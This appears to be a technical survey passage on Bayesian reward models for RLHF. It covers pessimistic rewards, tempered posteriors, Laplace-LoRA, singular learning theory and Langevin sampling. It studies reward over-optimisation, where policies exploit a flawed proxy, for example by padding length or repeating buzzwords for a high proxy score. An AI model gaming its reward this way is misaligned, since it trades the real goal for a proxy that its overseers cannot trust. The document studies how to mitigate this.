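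The shift reaches this maximum at $\beta=\sqrt{Ts_i}$ and shrinks below it, because $c=1/(2\beta)$ makes the penalty grow as $\beta$ falls. If the developer fixes $c$ instead, the shift is $\hat\theta_i/(\beta+2cTs_i)$, which rises towards $\hat\theta_i/(2cTs_i)$ as $\beta$ falls. In both cases the shift is most limited for the features with the most uncertain weights.

The zero point for the penalty is the reference model's average response, $\phi=0$, which all the sampled reward models score at 0.

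### An example with two features

Let $\phi_1$ be the length of a response and $\phi_2$ the confidence of its tone. Suppose the prior is flat and annotators gave 100 numerical ratings with a noise variance of 1. Numerical ratings keep the posterior exactly normal, whereas comparisons would not. In the rated responses, length varied as much as it does under the reference model, but tone had only a tenth of its usual standard deviation. The posterior variances are then $s=(0.01, 1)$.

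In one example, $\hat\theta=(1,1)$, $\beta=0.5$ and the true weights are $(1,-0.5)$. The estimated weight for length is correct. People dislike a confident tone, but its estimated weight is positive and 1.5 posterior standard deviations too high.

A policy trained on the point estimate shifts both features by 2, at a KL divergence of 4 nats. Its proxy reward is 4.00, but its gold reward is 1.00 because it gains 2 from length and loses 1 from tone.

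A policy trained on a single draw also earns an average gold reward of 1.00. Its KL divergence and proxy reward both average 6.02 at $T=1$ and 12.08 at $T=4$. The standard deviation of its gold reward rises from 1.02 at $T=1$ to 2.04 at $T=4$. If the developer raises $\beta$ to bring the average KL divergence back to 4, the average gold reward falls to 0.82 at $T=1$ and 0.58 at $T=4$.

The table gives the results for the pessimistic reward. Its last column shows what a policy trained on the point estimate would earn if the developer raised $\beta$ until its KL divergence matched that of the policy trained on the pessimistic reward.

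| $T$ | Shift in length | Shift in tone | KL (nats) | Gold reward | Point estimate at equal KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pessimism | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.99 | 1.43 | 3.03 | 1.28 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 1.92 | 0.40 | 2.33 | 1.72 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 1.85 | 0.22 | 2.39 | 1.74 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 1.72 | 0.12 | 2.44 | 1.67 | 0.78 |

Pessimism helps because at $T=1$ it cuts the shift in tone by 80% and the shift in length by only 4%. At a KL divergence of 2.33 nats, a policy trained on the true reward would reach a reward of 2.42. At the same KL, pessimism at $T=1$ gets 71% of that and the point estimate gets 32%, so the gain isn't a side effect of staying closer to the reference model.

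Gold reward peaks at about $T=1.6$. Raising the temperature further loses more gold reward on length than it recovers on tone. A developer could not find this peak from the ratings, because it depends on the true weights.

From $T=1$ to $T=4$ both shifts shrink, yet the KL divergence rises slightly because the penalty also narrows the distribution of each feature. This narrowing adds to the KL divergence without raising the expected true reward when that reward is linear. At $T=4$ it accounts for 0.95 of the 2.44 nats.

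The benefit depends on the two weights having different variances. If both had a variance of 0.5, pessimism at $T=1$ would shrink both shifts to 0.67 and the policy would earn 0.33. A policy optimised against the point estimate would earn 0.47 at the same KL divergence, so the developer would do better to ignore the posterior and raise $\beta$.

### What the hedge costs

If the true weights are $(1,1)$, so that the point estimate is exactly right, pessimism at $T=1$ earns 2.32 and the point estimate earns 4.00. Part of that difference comes from pessimism's lower KL divergence, but the point estimate still earns 3.06 at equal KL.

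These are also the averages over all true weights if the posterior at $T=1$ is correct, because gold reward is linear in $\theta^*$. Under that posterior, pessimism beats the point estimate for only about 15% of true weights, including $(1,-0.5)$. But pessimism makes bad outcomes less severe, raising the fifth percentile of gold reward from 0.69 to 1.59.

Likelihood tempering can give some protection without pessimism. Suppose the same posterior came from a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 2 on each weight. Tempering the likelihood at $T=4$ moves the posterior mean from $(1,1)$ to $(0.99, 0.40)$, since the prior matters most where the data are weak. A policy trained on that mean earns 1.57 if the true weights are $(1,-0.5)$ and 2.77 if they are $(1,1)$. This works only because the prior is centred on zero, and a prior that favoured a confident tone would move the estimate in the wrong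 direction.

Pessimism can also lower the reward. Suppose the true weights are $(-0.5, 1)$, so that length is bad and a confident tone is good, but every annotator rated longer answers higher out of habit. The posterior for the length weight is then narrow, but its estimate is 15 standard deviations from the true value. The penalty suppresses the confident tone and barely reduces length, so pessimism earns −0.56 at $T=1$ and −0.74 at $T=4$, while the point estimate still earns 1.00.

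### A true reward that curves

If the true reward is linear, the gold reward of a policy trained on $\hat\theta$ is proportional to $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$. It either rises or falls steadily as the divergence grows, so the model reproduces the overestimated proxy reward but not the rise followed by a fall that defines over-optimisation.

To get a rise and fall, let the benefit of length run out. Suppose the true reward is

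$$V(\phi)=\phi_1-\tfrac12(\phi_1^2-1)-\tfrac12\phi_2$$

The true reward rises with length up to one standard deviation above the reference model's average and falls beyond that, but the reward model is still linear. In the rated responses $\phi_1$ and $\phi_1^2$ are uncorrelated, so a least-squares fit gives length a weight of about 1 with or without the quadratic term in the true reward. We assume the estimate is again $(1,1)$.

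For a policy trained on the point estimate, the gold reward is now $\tfrac12 d-\tfrac12 d^2$, where $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$. Gao and colleagues fitted the same form, $d(a-b\,d)$, to best-of-N, and here $b$ comes from the curve. The match is only suggestive, because their reinforcement-learning runs followed a different formula.

At $\beta=0.5$ the policy trained on the point estimate earns −1.00, all of it from tone. Pessimism at $T=1$ raises the total to −0.11, but only 0.09 of the improvement comes from length and the other 0.80 comes from tone. The next table shows only the reward earned from length, which would be 0.78 for a policy trained on the true reward.

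| $T$ | From length, 100 ratings | From length, 1,000 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| No pessimism | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| 25 | 0.75 | 0.21 |

Raising $T$ barely helps until $T$ is very high. Halving the shift in length takes $T=\beta^2/s_1$, which is 25 with 100 ratings and 250 with 1,000. More data weakens the hedge because the ratings reduce the uncertainty about the slope but not the error from leaving out the curve. With 100 ratings, $T=25$ also removes almost all of the policy's shift in tone, even when a confident tone is good.

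Misspecified posteriors behave this way in general. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) proved that, under suitable conditions, the posterior concentrates on whatever the model can represent that is closest to the truth in KL divergence, even though no distribution in the model is correct. Bochkina (2022) explains in *Bernstein–von Mises theorem and misspecified models* that the posterior's variance also no longer matches the sampling variance of the estimate, which is how much the estimate would vary between datasets.

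A developer could choose $T$ to correct that width. In the curved example, the sampling variance of the length weight is 3.5 times its posterior variance, because the curve the model leaves out acts as extra noise. Setting $T=3.5$ makes the uncertainty about the slope accurate. But length then contributes only 0.28, since that uncertainty is about which straight line fits best, and the policy goes wrong because the true reward is curved.

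A reward model that included $\phi_1^2-1$ as a feature would learn the curve from the same 100 ratings. The feature's weight would come out near −0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.07. So the choice of features matters far more here than the temperature. The curve is harder to learn if it begins only beyond the lengths that annotators saw. A model with the right extra term would then be uncertain about that term's weight, and a penalty on disagreement could help.

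Raising $\beta$ works better than raising $T$ against this error. With pessimism at $T=1$, doubling $\beta$ from 0.5 to 1 raises the total gold reward from −0.11 to 0.25, at a KL divergence of 0.71 nats. Raising $T$ to 4 at the original $\beta$ gives the same reward, but at a KL divergence of 2.44 nats. As *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out, a KL penalty limits how far the policy can move but does not correct the proxy.

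In other solvable models, too, an imperfect reward calls for moderate optimisation. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* uses Bayesian linear regression to generate several answers and a separate linear judge to choose among them. More candidates always reduce the error when the judge's weights are close to the true ones, but when the weights are far off, exceeding the best number of candidates can increase it. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) derives a bound for a softened version of best-of-N, with one term for the attainable reward and another for the reward model's error. Stronger selection raises both terms, so an intermediate strength is best.

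### Reward error where the policy goes

Recent theory explains why the fit to the rated responses was so uninformative. Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, also assume $N(0,I)$ features and a policy weighted by $e^{r/\beta}$. Their true reward is a polynomial of one hidden direction and has an upper limit, a class that includes $\phi_1-\tfrac12\phi_1^2$. They bound the gold reward lost to errors in the reward model by a product of three main factors:

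- $1/\beta$;
- a coverage factor, which is large if the policies between the ideal one and the learned one produce responses that the fitting data rarely contain;
- the typical size of the reward error, measured on responses weighted towards high reward and ignoring any constant offset.

In the curved example, the reward model's typical error about length, with the constant offset removed, is 0.71 over the reference model's responses. For the same reward model, the error over the responses of a policy trained on the point estimate is 2.12 at $\beta=0.5$ and 10.0 at $\beta=0.1$.

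There is also a bound based on error on the reference model's responses, which Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove for bounded rewards. If the two rewards being compared lie between $-M$ and $M$, its constant may be as large as $e^{2M/\beta}/\beta$. For $M=1$, that is 109 at $\beta=0.5$ and almost 5 billion at $\beta=0.1$. These are worst cases, but they show that the bound guarantees little at low $\beta$, even when the average fit is good.

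*Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy, 2024) studies least squares when the model cannot represent the truth and the test inputs differ from the training inputs. Let $C$ be the largest factor by which any input becomes more common at test time. The paper proves that in the worst case, even with unlimited data, the squared error due to misspecification is $C$ times larger at test time.

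Their construction has two candidate predictors. Suppose one is wrong by 0.05 everywhere, and the other is wrong by 0.5 on 1% of the training inputs and correct on the rest. Both have a mean squared error of 0.0025, so a tiny change can make least squares select the second. If the test inputs all come from that 1%, the second predictor's squared error is 0.25. For a policy trained with a KL penalty, $C$ can be as large as $e^{R/\beta}$, where $R$ is the range of the proxy reward. With $R=1$, this bound is 7.4 at $\beta=0.5$, and it grows steeply as $\beta$ falls.

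Amortila and colleagues also give a method that avoids the amplification. It compares each candidate with every other candidate only on the inputs where their predictions differ by more than a threshold, so slightly better predictions elsewhere can't offset large errors in one region. But the method needs at least one candidate that is nearly right everywhere. It would not help the linear reward model, because no straight line fits a curve closely over a wide range.

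Higuchi and colleagues analyse a different remedy, fitting the reward model with weight $e^{y/\beta}$ on each response with rating $y$, so that highly rated responses count more. In the curved example with $\beta=0.5$ and plenty of data, this lowers the fitted slope for length from 1 to 1/3. The policy then shifts length by 2/3, exactly as far as a policy trained on the true reward would. Length contributes 0.44, more than it does with pessimism at $T=4$, although the reward model is still linear and has no measure of uncertainty.

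The drawback is that a few ratings get most of the weight. With a noise variance of 1, the 100 weighted ratings carry about as much information as one unweighted rating, by the usual formula for effective sample size. In the bounds of Higuchi and colleagues, the learning cost likewise grows as $\beta$ falls. They suggest choosing a $\beta$ that keeps this cost within a set tolerance. The cost can rise further when the weights come from an imperfect proxy instead of the ratings themselves, because the fit may then concentrate on responses that the proxy overrates.

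Collecting fresh ratings also fits the reward model to the current policy's responses, but a linear model remains a poor guide. If annotators rate only responses from the policy trained on $\hat\theta$, which average 2 in length, the new slope for length is −1, and the next policy would shift just as far towards short answers. Mixing equal numbers of old and new responses gives a slope of 0.

*Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a regret bound for learners that receive a new reward after every action. Regret here is the shortfall in the training objective, including the KL penalty. If the best available reward function is wrong by at most $\zeta$ on any response, the bound on average regret per round falls towards a multiple of $\zeta^2/\beta$, rather than zero, as the number of rounds grows.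 The unlimited curve violates the assumption that the error is capped at every response.

The linear version of the model has a loss of the same form. Training on $\hat\theta$ instead of $\theta^*$ lowers the objective by exactly $|\theta^*-\hat\theta|^2/(2\beta)$. For true weights $(1,-0.5)$, the loss is 2.25 at $\beta=0.5$ and 4.5 at $\beta=0.25$. When the model can represent the true reward, more ratings that vary tone would shrink this loss towards zero.

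## Where Gaussian, single-mode posteriors fail for large reward networks

The solvable model's formulas require a Gaussian posterior over the reward weights. A network with millions of parameters doesn't have one, so developers who want error bars on its scores often fit a Gaussian around the trained weights, which is called the Laplace approximation. This works well for small linear models and has given encouraging results against over-optimisation, but it misses much of how temperature changes a network's posterior. In particular, it cannot represent a warm posterior that has moved to a different, cruder solution.

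### A Gaussian over a linear reward head

The simplest version freezes every layer of the network except the output layer, or "head", and treats only the head's weights $\theta$ as uncertain. The frozen layers map each prompt and response to an embedding vector $z$, and the reward is $\theta\cdot z$. The approximation then takes four steps.

1. Find the MAP estimate $\hat\theta$ by minimising the Bradley–Terry loss plus a penalty $\tfrac{\tau}{2}|\theta|^2$, where $\tau$ is the precision of a normal prior centred on zero.
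2. Compute the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the negative log posterior, at $\hat\theta$:

$$H=\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i(1-p_i)\,\delta_i\delta_i^{\top}+\tau I$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the winner's embedding minus the loser's, and $p_i$ is the predicted probability that the winner wins.

3. Replace the posterior with the normal distribution $N(\hat\theta,H^{-1})$. Near its peak the log posterior is roughly quadratic, and the exponential of a quadratic is a normal density.
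4. Give each response a score with mean $\hat\theta\cdot z$ and variance $z^{\top}H^{-1}z$.

Full tempering divides all of $H$ by $T$, while likelihood tempering divides only the sum over comparisons and also moves $\hat\theta$.

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) used this version for a reward model built on Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. A Hessian for the whole network would have about 5 quadrillion entries. It might also be indefinite, meaning the curvature is negative in some directions and the formula gives no valid variance there. The head has only about 512 weights, so its Hessian has about 262,000 entries.

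For a linear head the approximation is often good, because the negative log posterior is convex and so there is only one mode. In the earlier example with ten unanimous comparisons, the Laplace approximation gives the sum of the two weights a standard deviation of 0.83, compared with 0.86 for the exact posterior, and it matches the exact posterior for the untested difference. Its main weakness is the frozen embedding. If the embedding doesn't distinguish an informative response from a padded one, every sampled head makes the same mistake.

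The formula $z^{\top}H^{-1}z$ also measures uncertainty relative to a response whose embedding is zero, and there may be no such response. It makes more sense to subtract the embedding of a reference response from $z$ first.

### Extending it to low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) can change the whole network by training few parameters. It keeps each pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and adds the product of two thin trainable matrices, giving $W_0+BA$. For a 512-by-512 matrix and an adapter of rank 8, $A$ and $B$ have 8,192 entries between them, whereas the full matrix has 262,144.

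*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced Laplace-LoRA, which puts a Gaussian over the entries of $A$ and $B$. The exact Hessian is still too large, so Laplace-LoRA makes two simplifications, summarised in *Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (2026). The method replaces the Hessian with the Fisher information $F$, which is built from squared slopes of the log-likelihood and so never has negative curvature. It also computes $F$ separately for each layer, as a product of one matrix for the layer's inputs and one for its outputs.

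The reward is no longer linear in the parameters, so the method replaces the network with its tangent at the trained parameters $\hat\theta$:

$$r_\theta(x,y)\approx r_{\hat\theta}(x,y)+J(x,y)\,(\theta-\hat\theta)$$

where $J$ is the gradient of the score with respect to the parameters. The score then has a normal distribution with mean $r_{\hat\theta}(x,y)$ and variance

$$J\,(F+\tau I)^{-1}J^{\top}$$

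*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026) describes the method as taking $\hat\theta$ from ordinary fine-tuning. The Gaussian is therefore centred on the best fit to the data, which may not be the MAP estimate under the prior.

Laplace-LoRA treats $A$ and $B$ as separate layers and so ignores the correlation between them. This can change the score's variance as much as a change in temperature would. Suppose the score is the product $ab$ of two weights, the best fit is $a=b=1$, and annotators gave $n$ direct ratings of the score with a noise variance of 1. The score's variance should be about $1/n$, but the layer-by-layer calculation gives $2/n$, the same variance that raising $T$ from 1 to 2 would give.

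### An early test against over-optimisation

Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) applied Laplace-LoRA to reward models in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, using the set-up of Coste and colleagues. The gold model, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained on human preferences, labelled pairs of responses from a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. The proxy was a 70-million-parameter model with rank-8 adapters. These models are small and old by current standards.

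The team generated 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and applied best-of-N with three rewards: the plain proxy score, the score minus $k$ times its standard deviation, and the score minus $k$ times its variance. Choosing from all 12,500 responses corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats.

With the plain score, gold reward rose and then began to fall at very large $N$. Both penalties helped considerably, mainly at high KL. The variance penalty was perhaps slightly better at low KL and was more robust to large values of $k$. A later version of the paper also reports gains over ensembles, and further gains from combining the two methods.

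Under full tempering, only the product $kT$ matters, or $k\sqrt T$ for the standard-deviation penalty, so varying $k$ also shows the effect of varying the temperature.

The first version of the paper tests only best-of-N. The later version concludes that the method also helps in full RLHF, where it achieved the highest gold reward without a KL penalty. An appendix shows how a badly over-optimised policy responded when asked for an example of a company that gives back to the community. The response was a long paragraph repeating "compliance", "integrity" and "quality", with a proxy reward of 7.1 and a gold reward of −0.9.

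### Why sampled weights do worse than the tangent

Yang and colleagues cite several studies in which the linearised network predicted better than the actual network run with weights drawn from the Gaussian, although using the actual network might seem more faithful.

A Gaussian posterior can fail even when the score is the product $ab$ of two weights. Suppose each weight has a standard normal prior and plentiful data fix $ab$ at 1, so the settings that fit lie on the curve $b=1/a$. A Gaussian that uses the full Fisher information at $a=b=1$ instead spreads along the tangent to the curve at that point, with variance $T$ under full tempering. At a distance $s$ from the point along the tangent, the product is $1-s^2/2$, so the average score of networks with sampled weights is about $1-T/2$. This is 0.5 at $T=1$, 0 at $T=2$ and −1 at $T=4$.

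Raising this Gaussian's temperature eventually reverses the average preference, even though every likely parameter setting in the true posterior has a product close to 1. The linearised score stays at 1 because moving along the tangent doesn't change the product to first order.

A developer who draws reward models from a Laplace approximation should therefore linearise them. The solvable model then describes the spread of the draws well, with the gradient $J$ in place of the features. As in that model, full tempering protects against over-optimisation only if the developer also penalises disagreement between the draws.

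### Confident rankings add almost no curvature

Each comparison has weight $p(1-p)$ in the Hessian, which is 0.25 when the two scores are equal, 0.045 when they differ by 3 and 0.0066 when they differ by 5. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for reward models with error bars, points out that ambiguous pairs therefore count for more.

A large network can often separate its training pairs by a wide margin. If it correctly ranks 10,000 pairs that all test the same direction, each with a reward gap of 8, together they add as much curvature as about 13 pairs with equal scores. The width of the Gaussian then depends heavily on the prior precision $\tau$, which carries little information about what the annotators knew.

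Unanimous agreement among annotators can leave a weight less certain than disagreement would. Suppose that in each of 1,000 comparisons only one response has a correct final answer, and annotators always prefer it. With a standard normal prior, the weight on correctness is 5.2 with a standard deviation of 0.40. If annotators had split evenly, the weight would be 0 with a standard deviation of 0.06. The larger uncertainty is reasonable, since unanimity shows that correctness matters a lot without showing how much. But a variance penalty then deducts 40 times as much for correctness as for a feature on which annotators were evenly split.

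*RewardUQ* leaves out the factors $p(1-p)$ to save computation, as earlier work did, so it counts every pair equally. In this example, the standard deviation drops from 0.40 to 0.03, which is equivalent to tempering that one weight at $T=0.006$. Directions that no comparison tested keep their prior width.

### Equivalent modes and different ones

A network computes the same function if two of its hidden units swap places along with their incoming and outgoing weights. Plummer (2026), in *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models*, uses this as a standard example of parameters that the data cannot identify. The units in a layer of ten can be ordered in 3.6 million ways, so the posterior has millions of equivalent modes.

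These copies do little harm, because they all score any given response the same, so a Gaussian around one of them represents them all. But to obtain the posterior-mean reward, a developer has to average scores rather than weights. In the product example, $a=b=1$ and $a=b=-1$ both give a score of 1, but their average, $a=b=0$, gives a score of 0.

Modes that rank responses differently are a more serious problem. One mode might rely on the facts in a response and another on its length, and both might fit the comparisons fairly well. A Gaussian fitted at the first mode gives no information about the second. Raising $T$ makes the Gaussian wider but doesn't change how the posterior divides its probability between the two modes.

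### Flat directions and the learning coefficient

LoRA also has a continuous symmetry, because $(BG)(G^{-1}A)$ equals $BA$ for any invertible $G$. Lakkapragada (2025) notes this for low-rank networks in general in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*. In a rank-8 adapter, this symmetry gives 64 directions along which no score changes. These are under 1% of the 8,192 directions in the example above, and they don't affect the linearised network's scores either, because its gradient along them is zero. The weights have much more freedom if fitting the data requires a change of lower rank than the adapter allows, because wherever a column of $B$ is zero, the matching row of $A$ can take any value.

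Classical theory predicts that a posterior becomes normal as data accumulate, but it assumes that the Fisher information is invertible. Neural networks generally violate this assumption, which makes them singular models. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory, which is based on algebraic geometry, describes their posteriors.

A single weight is enough to show the difference. Suppose a reward contains $w^2$ times some feature that people don't care about. The best value is $w=0$, and near it the excess loss per comparison grows like $w^4$. Taking it to be exactly $w^4$ and ignoring the prior, the tempered posterior is

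$$p_T(w)\propto \exp(-n\,w^4/T)$$

The posterior's width is proportional to $(T/n)^{1/4}$. Doubling $T$ widens it by a factor of 1.19, compared with 1.41 for a Gaussian. Doubling the width from its value at $T=1$ requires $T=16$, whereas a Gaussian requires only $T=4$.

The Laplace approximation fails badly here because the second derivative of $w^4$ at zero is zero, so only the prior determines the approximation's width. With a standard normal prior and $n=10{,}000$, its standard deviation is 1, while the true posterior's at $T=1$ is 0.058. Weights drawn from that Gaussian would have an average excess loss, summed over the dataset, of 30,000 nats, compared with 0.25 under the true posterior. The linearised network instead understates the uncertainty, because the slope of $w^2$ at zero is zero and this weight therefore contributes none.

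The learning coefficient $\lambda$ generalises this example. Near a solution, the volume of parameter settings with excess loss per comparison below $\varepsilon$ shrinks like $\varepsilon^{\lambda}$ as $\varepsilon$ falls, apart from logarithmic factors. In a regular model with $d$ parameters, this region is an ellipsoid, so $\lambda=d/2$. For $w^4$, it is the interval $|w|<\varepsilon^{1/4}$, so $\lambda=1/4$.

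The effect of temperature follows from this volume. The density of the excess loss $\varepsilon$ under the tempered posterior is proportional to $\varepsilon^{\lambda-1}e^{-n\varepsilon/T}$. This is a gamma distribution, and the average excess loss over the whole dataset is

$$n\,\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon]=\lambda T$$

The Gaussian formula gives $dT/2$, which can be far too large for a network. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) prove a general version that covers both reinforcement learning and supervised learning.

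Researchers usually have to approximate $\lambda$ by sampling near a trained network. Lakkapragada estimated $\lambda$ for products of a 100-by-$r$ and an $r$-by-100 matrix, where theory gives $\lambda = r(200-r)/2$. The estimates followed the shape of the predicted curve, but the fitted coefficients were about 13% too low.

### How warming can change the solution

Suppose the posterior has two candidate solutions. One is a crude rule with a higher loss and a small $\lambda$, and the other is accurate but has a larger $\lambda$. Likelihood tempering gives a solution with loss $L$ per comparison a probability proportional to $e^{-nL/T}$ times the volume of settings that fit about equally well. That volume is roughly $(T/n)^{\lambda}$, because settings whose excess loss is much above $T/n$ have little probability. The negative log of the product is the local free energy:

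$$F=\frac{nL}{T}+\lambda\log\frac{n}{T}$$

The solution with the lower free energy holds more of the posterior mass. Raising $T$ shrinks the fit term in proportion to $1/T$ but the volume term only logarithmically, so fit loses influence faster than volume does.

Suppose there are $n=50{,}000$ comparisons, the accurate solution's average loss is 0.002 lower than the crude one's, and the crude solution's $\lambda$ is 5 lower. At $T=1$ the accurate solution gains $50{,}000\times0.002=100$ nats from its better fit and loses $5\log 50{,}000=54$ nats from its smaller volume, so it has nearly all the posterior mass. The two solutions have equal mass at $T=1.97$.

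Suppose the crude rule is "longer is better" and scores a padded response 3, while the accurate solution scores it 0. The table shows what happens if these are the only two solutions and the spread within each is negligible.

| $T$ | Gain from fit (nats) | Loss from volume (nats) | Share of crude rule | Mean score of padded response | Variance of that score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | 54.1 | 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
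| 1.8 | 55.6 | 51.2 | 1% | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| 1.9 | 52.6 | 50.9 | 15% | 0.45 | 1.14 |
| 2 | 50.0 | 50.6 | 65% | 1.96 | 2.04 |
| 2.1 | 47.6 | 50.4 | 94% | 2.82 | 0.50 |
| 2.2 | 45.5 | 50.2 | 99% | 2.97 | 0.08 |

Physicists call such an abrupt change a phase transition. A Gaussian fitted at the accurate solution would not show it and would predict a mean score of 0 throughout.

In this example, disagreement among the sampled reward models peaks near $T=2$ and then almost disappears, because nearly all the draws follow the length rule. Raising the temperature is meant to increase that disagreement so that a pessimistic policy avoids doubtful responses. With $c=0.5$, the pessimistic reward $\mu-c\sigma^2$ for the padded response rises from −0.12 at $T=1.9$ to 2.93 at $T=2.2$, so a developer who made this change for safety would end up with a policy that pads.

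Whether a given temperature is risky depends on the size of the dataset, because the free energy depends on $n$ and $T$ only through $n/T$, the effective number of comparisons. In this example, the crude rule dominates when $n/T$ falls below about 25,400. With 500,000 comparisons, this happens above about $T=20$, and with 20,000 it already happens at $T=1$.

The crude rule is sometimes right. If a copying error had duplicated every comparison, only 25,000 would be distinct, $T=2$ would be the correct likelihood temperature, and the data would not justify the more complex solution. The rule gives the wrong answer when the comparisons are sound and a developer raises $T$ only as a safety margin.

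An identity in Plummer's paper could give some warning. For any response $y$,

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}_T[r_\theta(y)]}{d(1/T)}=\mathrm{Cov}_T\big(r_\theta(y),\,\log L(\theta)\big)$$

where $L(\theta)$ is the likelihood of all the comparisons. If the sampled reward models that fit the data worse also give padded responses higher scores, warming raises the average score of padding. The identity holds for likelihood tempering of any posterior, Gaussian or not, and a developer can estimate the covariance from draws at a single temperature. Those draws must include both solutions, though. A sampler that never leaves the accurate one would give no warning.

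### Evidence from small networks

The best direct evidence for such a switch comes from a tiny autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reproduces it. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) studied one with six input features and two hidden dimensions. Good solutions arrange the features as corners of a regular polygon. A pentagon leaves out one feature and has $\lambda=7$ and a loss of 0.069, while a hexagon includes all six and has $\lambda=8.5$ and a loss of 0.048.

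The free energy formula predicts that the posterior moves from the pentagon to the hexagon at about $n=600$. In experiments that sampled the posterior at different values of $n$, using ten datasets for each, the change occurred between 600 and 700. The experiments varied only the amount of data, but because the formula depends on $n/T$, the result also supports its prediction about temperature. Below $n=400$ it was hard to tell which polygon a sample belonged to, so the comparison with theory is less reliable there.

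Elliott and colleagues tested related predictions in reinforcement learning. They trained a convolutional network to move a mouse to a piece of cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. In one set-up, the cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and in a random cell in the rest. During training, the agent first learned to move up or left with equal probability, then to head for the top-left region, collecting cheese on the way if it could, and finally to go straight to the cheese. Regret fell sharply at each change, and the estimated $\lambda$ rose.

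Like a length rule, the intermediate policy often succeeds without tracking the real goal. But the experiment followed ordinary training at a fixed setting and did not sample a posterior at several temperatures. Elliott and colleagues describe the exact relation between such training and the posterior as an open problem. Their theorem also requires a technical condition on the variance of the loss. Their main assumption guarantees this condition at the best solutions, but it would need to be checked at a worse one, such as a crude rule.

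Plummer varied the temperature in a network with ten hidden units that learned from data generated by another network. Cooling switched off redundant units and warming brought them back, which seems to contradict the idea that warm posteriors prefer simple solutions. Warming probably brought them back because a very warm posterior approaches the prior, under which every unit has some random weight. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, stresses that "simpler" in this theory means a smaller $\lambda$, not fewer parameters. Warming favours solutions that occupy a lot of parameter space, and a person might not call them simple.

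The change can also be gradual. Plummer (2026), in *Singular Fluctuation as Specific Heat in Bayesian Learning*, fitted a mixture of two normal distributions to 200 data points at temperatures from 0.5 to 4. The posterior narrowed smoothly as the temperature fell.

None of these experiments used a reward model, so applying their results to RLHF is an extrapolation. The gaps of 0.002 and 5 in the example are invented. The rule "longer is better" plausibly has a small learning coefficient $\lambda$, since one easily computed feature is enough to implement it. But a reward model starts from a pretrained language model, which may make a more accurate rule easy to implement too, so that rule's $\lambda$ could be just as small.

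It is also unclear how well the theory applies to reward models trained in the usual way. *Math for AI safety* notes that it is exact for Bayesian learning but doesn't directly cover stochastic gradient descent. Chen and colleagues never saw the change from pentagon to hexagon during ordinary training, although it was clear in the posterior. They suggest that the two solutions may be too far apart or separated by a high loss barrier. Such a barrier could also trap a sampler. If a developer starts a chain at the accurate solution and raises the temperature, they may see no change at $T=2.2$, even if 99% of the posterior lies elsewhere.

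## Replica exchange: sampling at several temperatures at once

To measure how a posterior divides its probability between a crude rule and an accurate solution, a developer needs a sampler that can move between the two. Replica exchange, also called parallel tempering, runs one sampler at the temperature of interest and others at higher temperatures, where such moves are easier, and lets the samplers swap states. It can sample separate modes in the correct proportions, but it needs more samplers as the network grows.

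### Langevin sampling

Each sampler is usually a noisy form of gradient descent. Let the energy $U(\theta)$ be the negative log posterior, so that probable parameter settings have low energy. Langevin sampling repeats the update

$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k-\eta\,\nabla U(\theta_k)+\sqrt{2\eta T}\,\xi_k$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\xi_k$ is fresh standard normal noise. The gradient pulls the parameters towards low energy and the noise pushes them away. With small steps, a long run (a "chain") visits each setting in proportion to $e^{-U/T}$, which is the fully tempered posterior. At $T=0$ the update is ordinary gradient descent. To temper only the likelihood, a developer divides the log-likelihood inside $U$ by $T$ and sets the noise to $\sqrt{2\eta}$.

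Computing the exact gradient takes a pass through all the data. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh introduced in 2011, estimates it from a small random batch instead. The estimate's error acts as extra noise, so the chain runs hotter than intended. In a direction where the energy is $\tfrac12h\theta^2$ and the gradient estimate has variance $s^2$, the chain settles at a variance of

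$$\frac{T+\eta s^2/2}{h\,(1-\eta h/2)}$$

instead of $T/h$. The term $\eta s^2/2$ is the heat from the batches, and the factor $1-\eta h/2$ is the error from taking finite steps. With $\eta h=0.5$, the steps alone inflate the variance by a third.

The batch term is usually the larger problem. If the model is correct and the data supply all the curvature, $s^2$ is about $nh/B$ for $n$ comparisons in batches of $B$. With 50,000 comparisons and batches of 64, a chain set to $T=1$ runs at about $T=4.9$ in a direction where $\eta h=0.01$. It runs at about 1.4 in a direction with a tenth of the curvature, so the actual temperature differs between directions. Keeping the excess below 0.1 in the first direction requires $\eta h$ of about 0.00026. The chain then needs about 4,000 steps to forget its position in that direction, and 100 times as many in a direction with 100 times less curvature.

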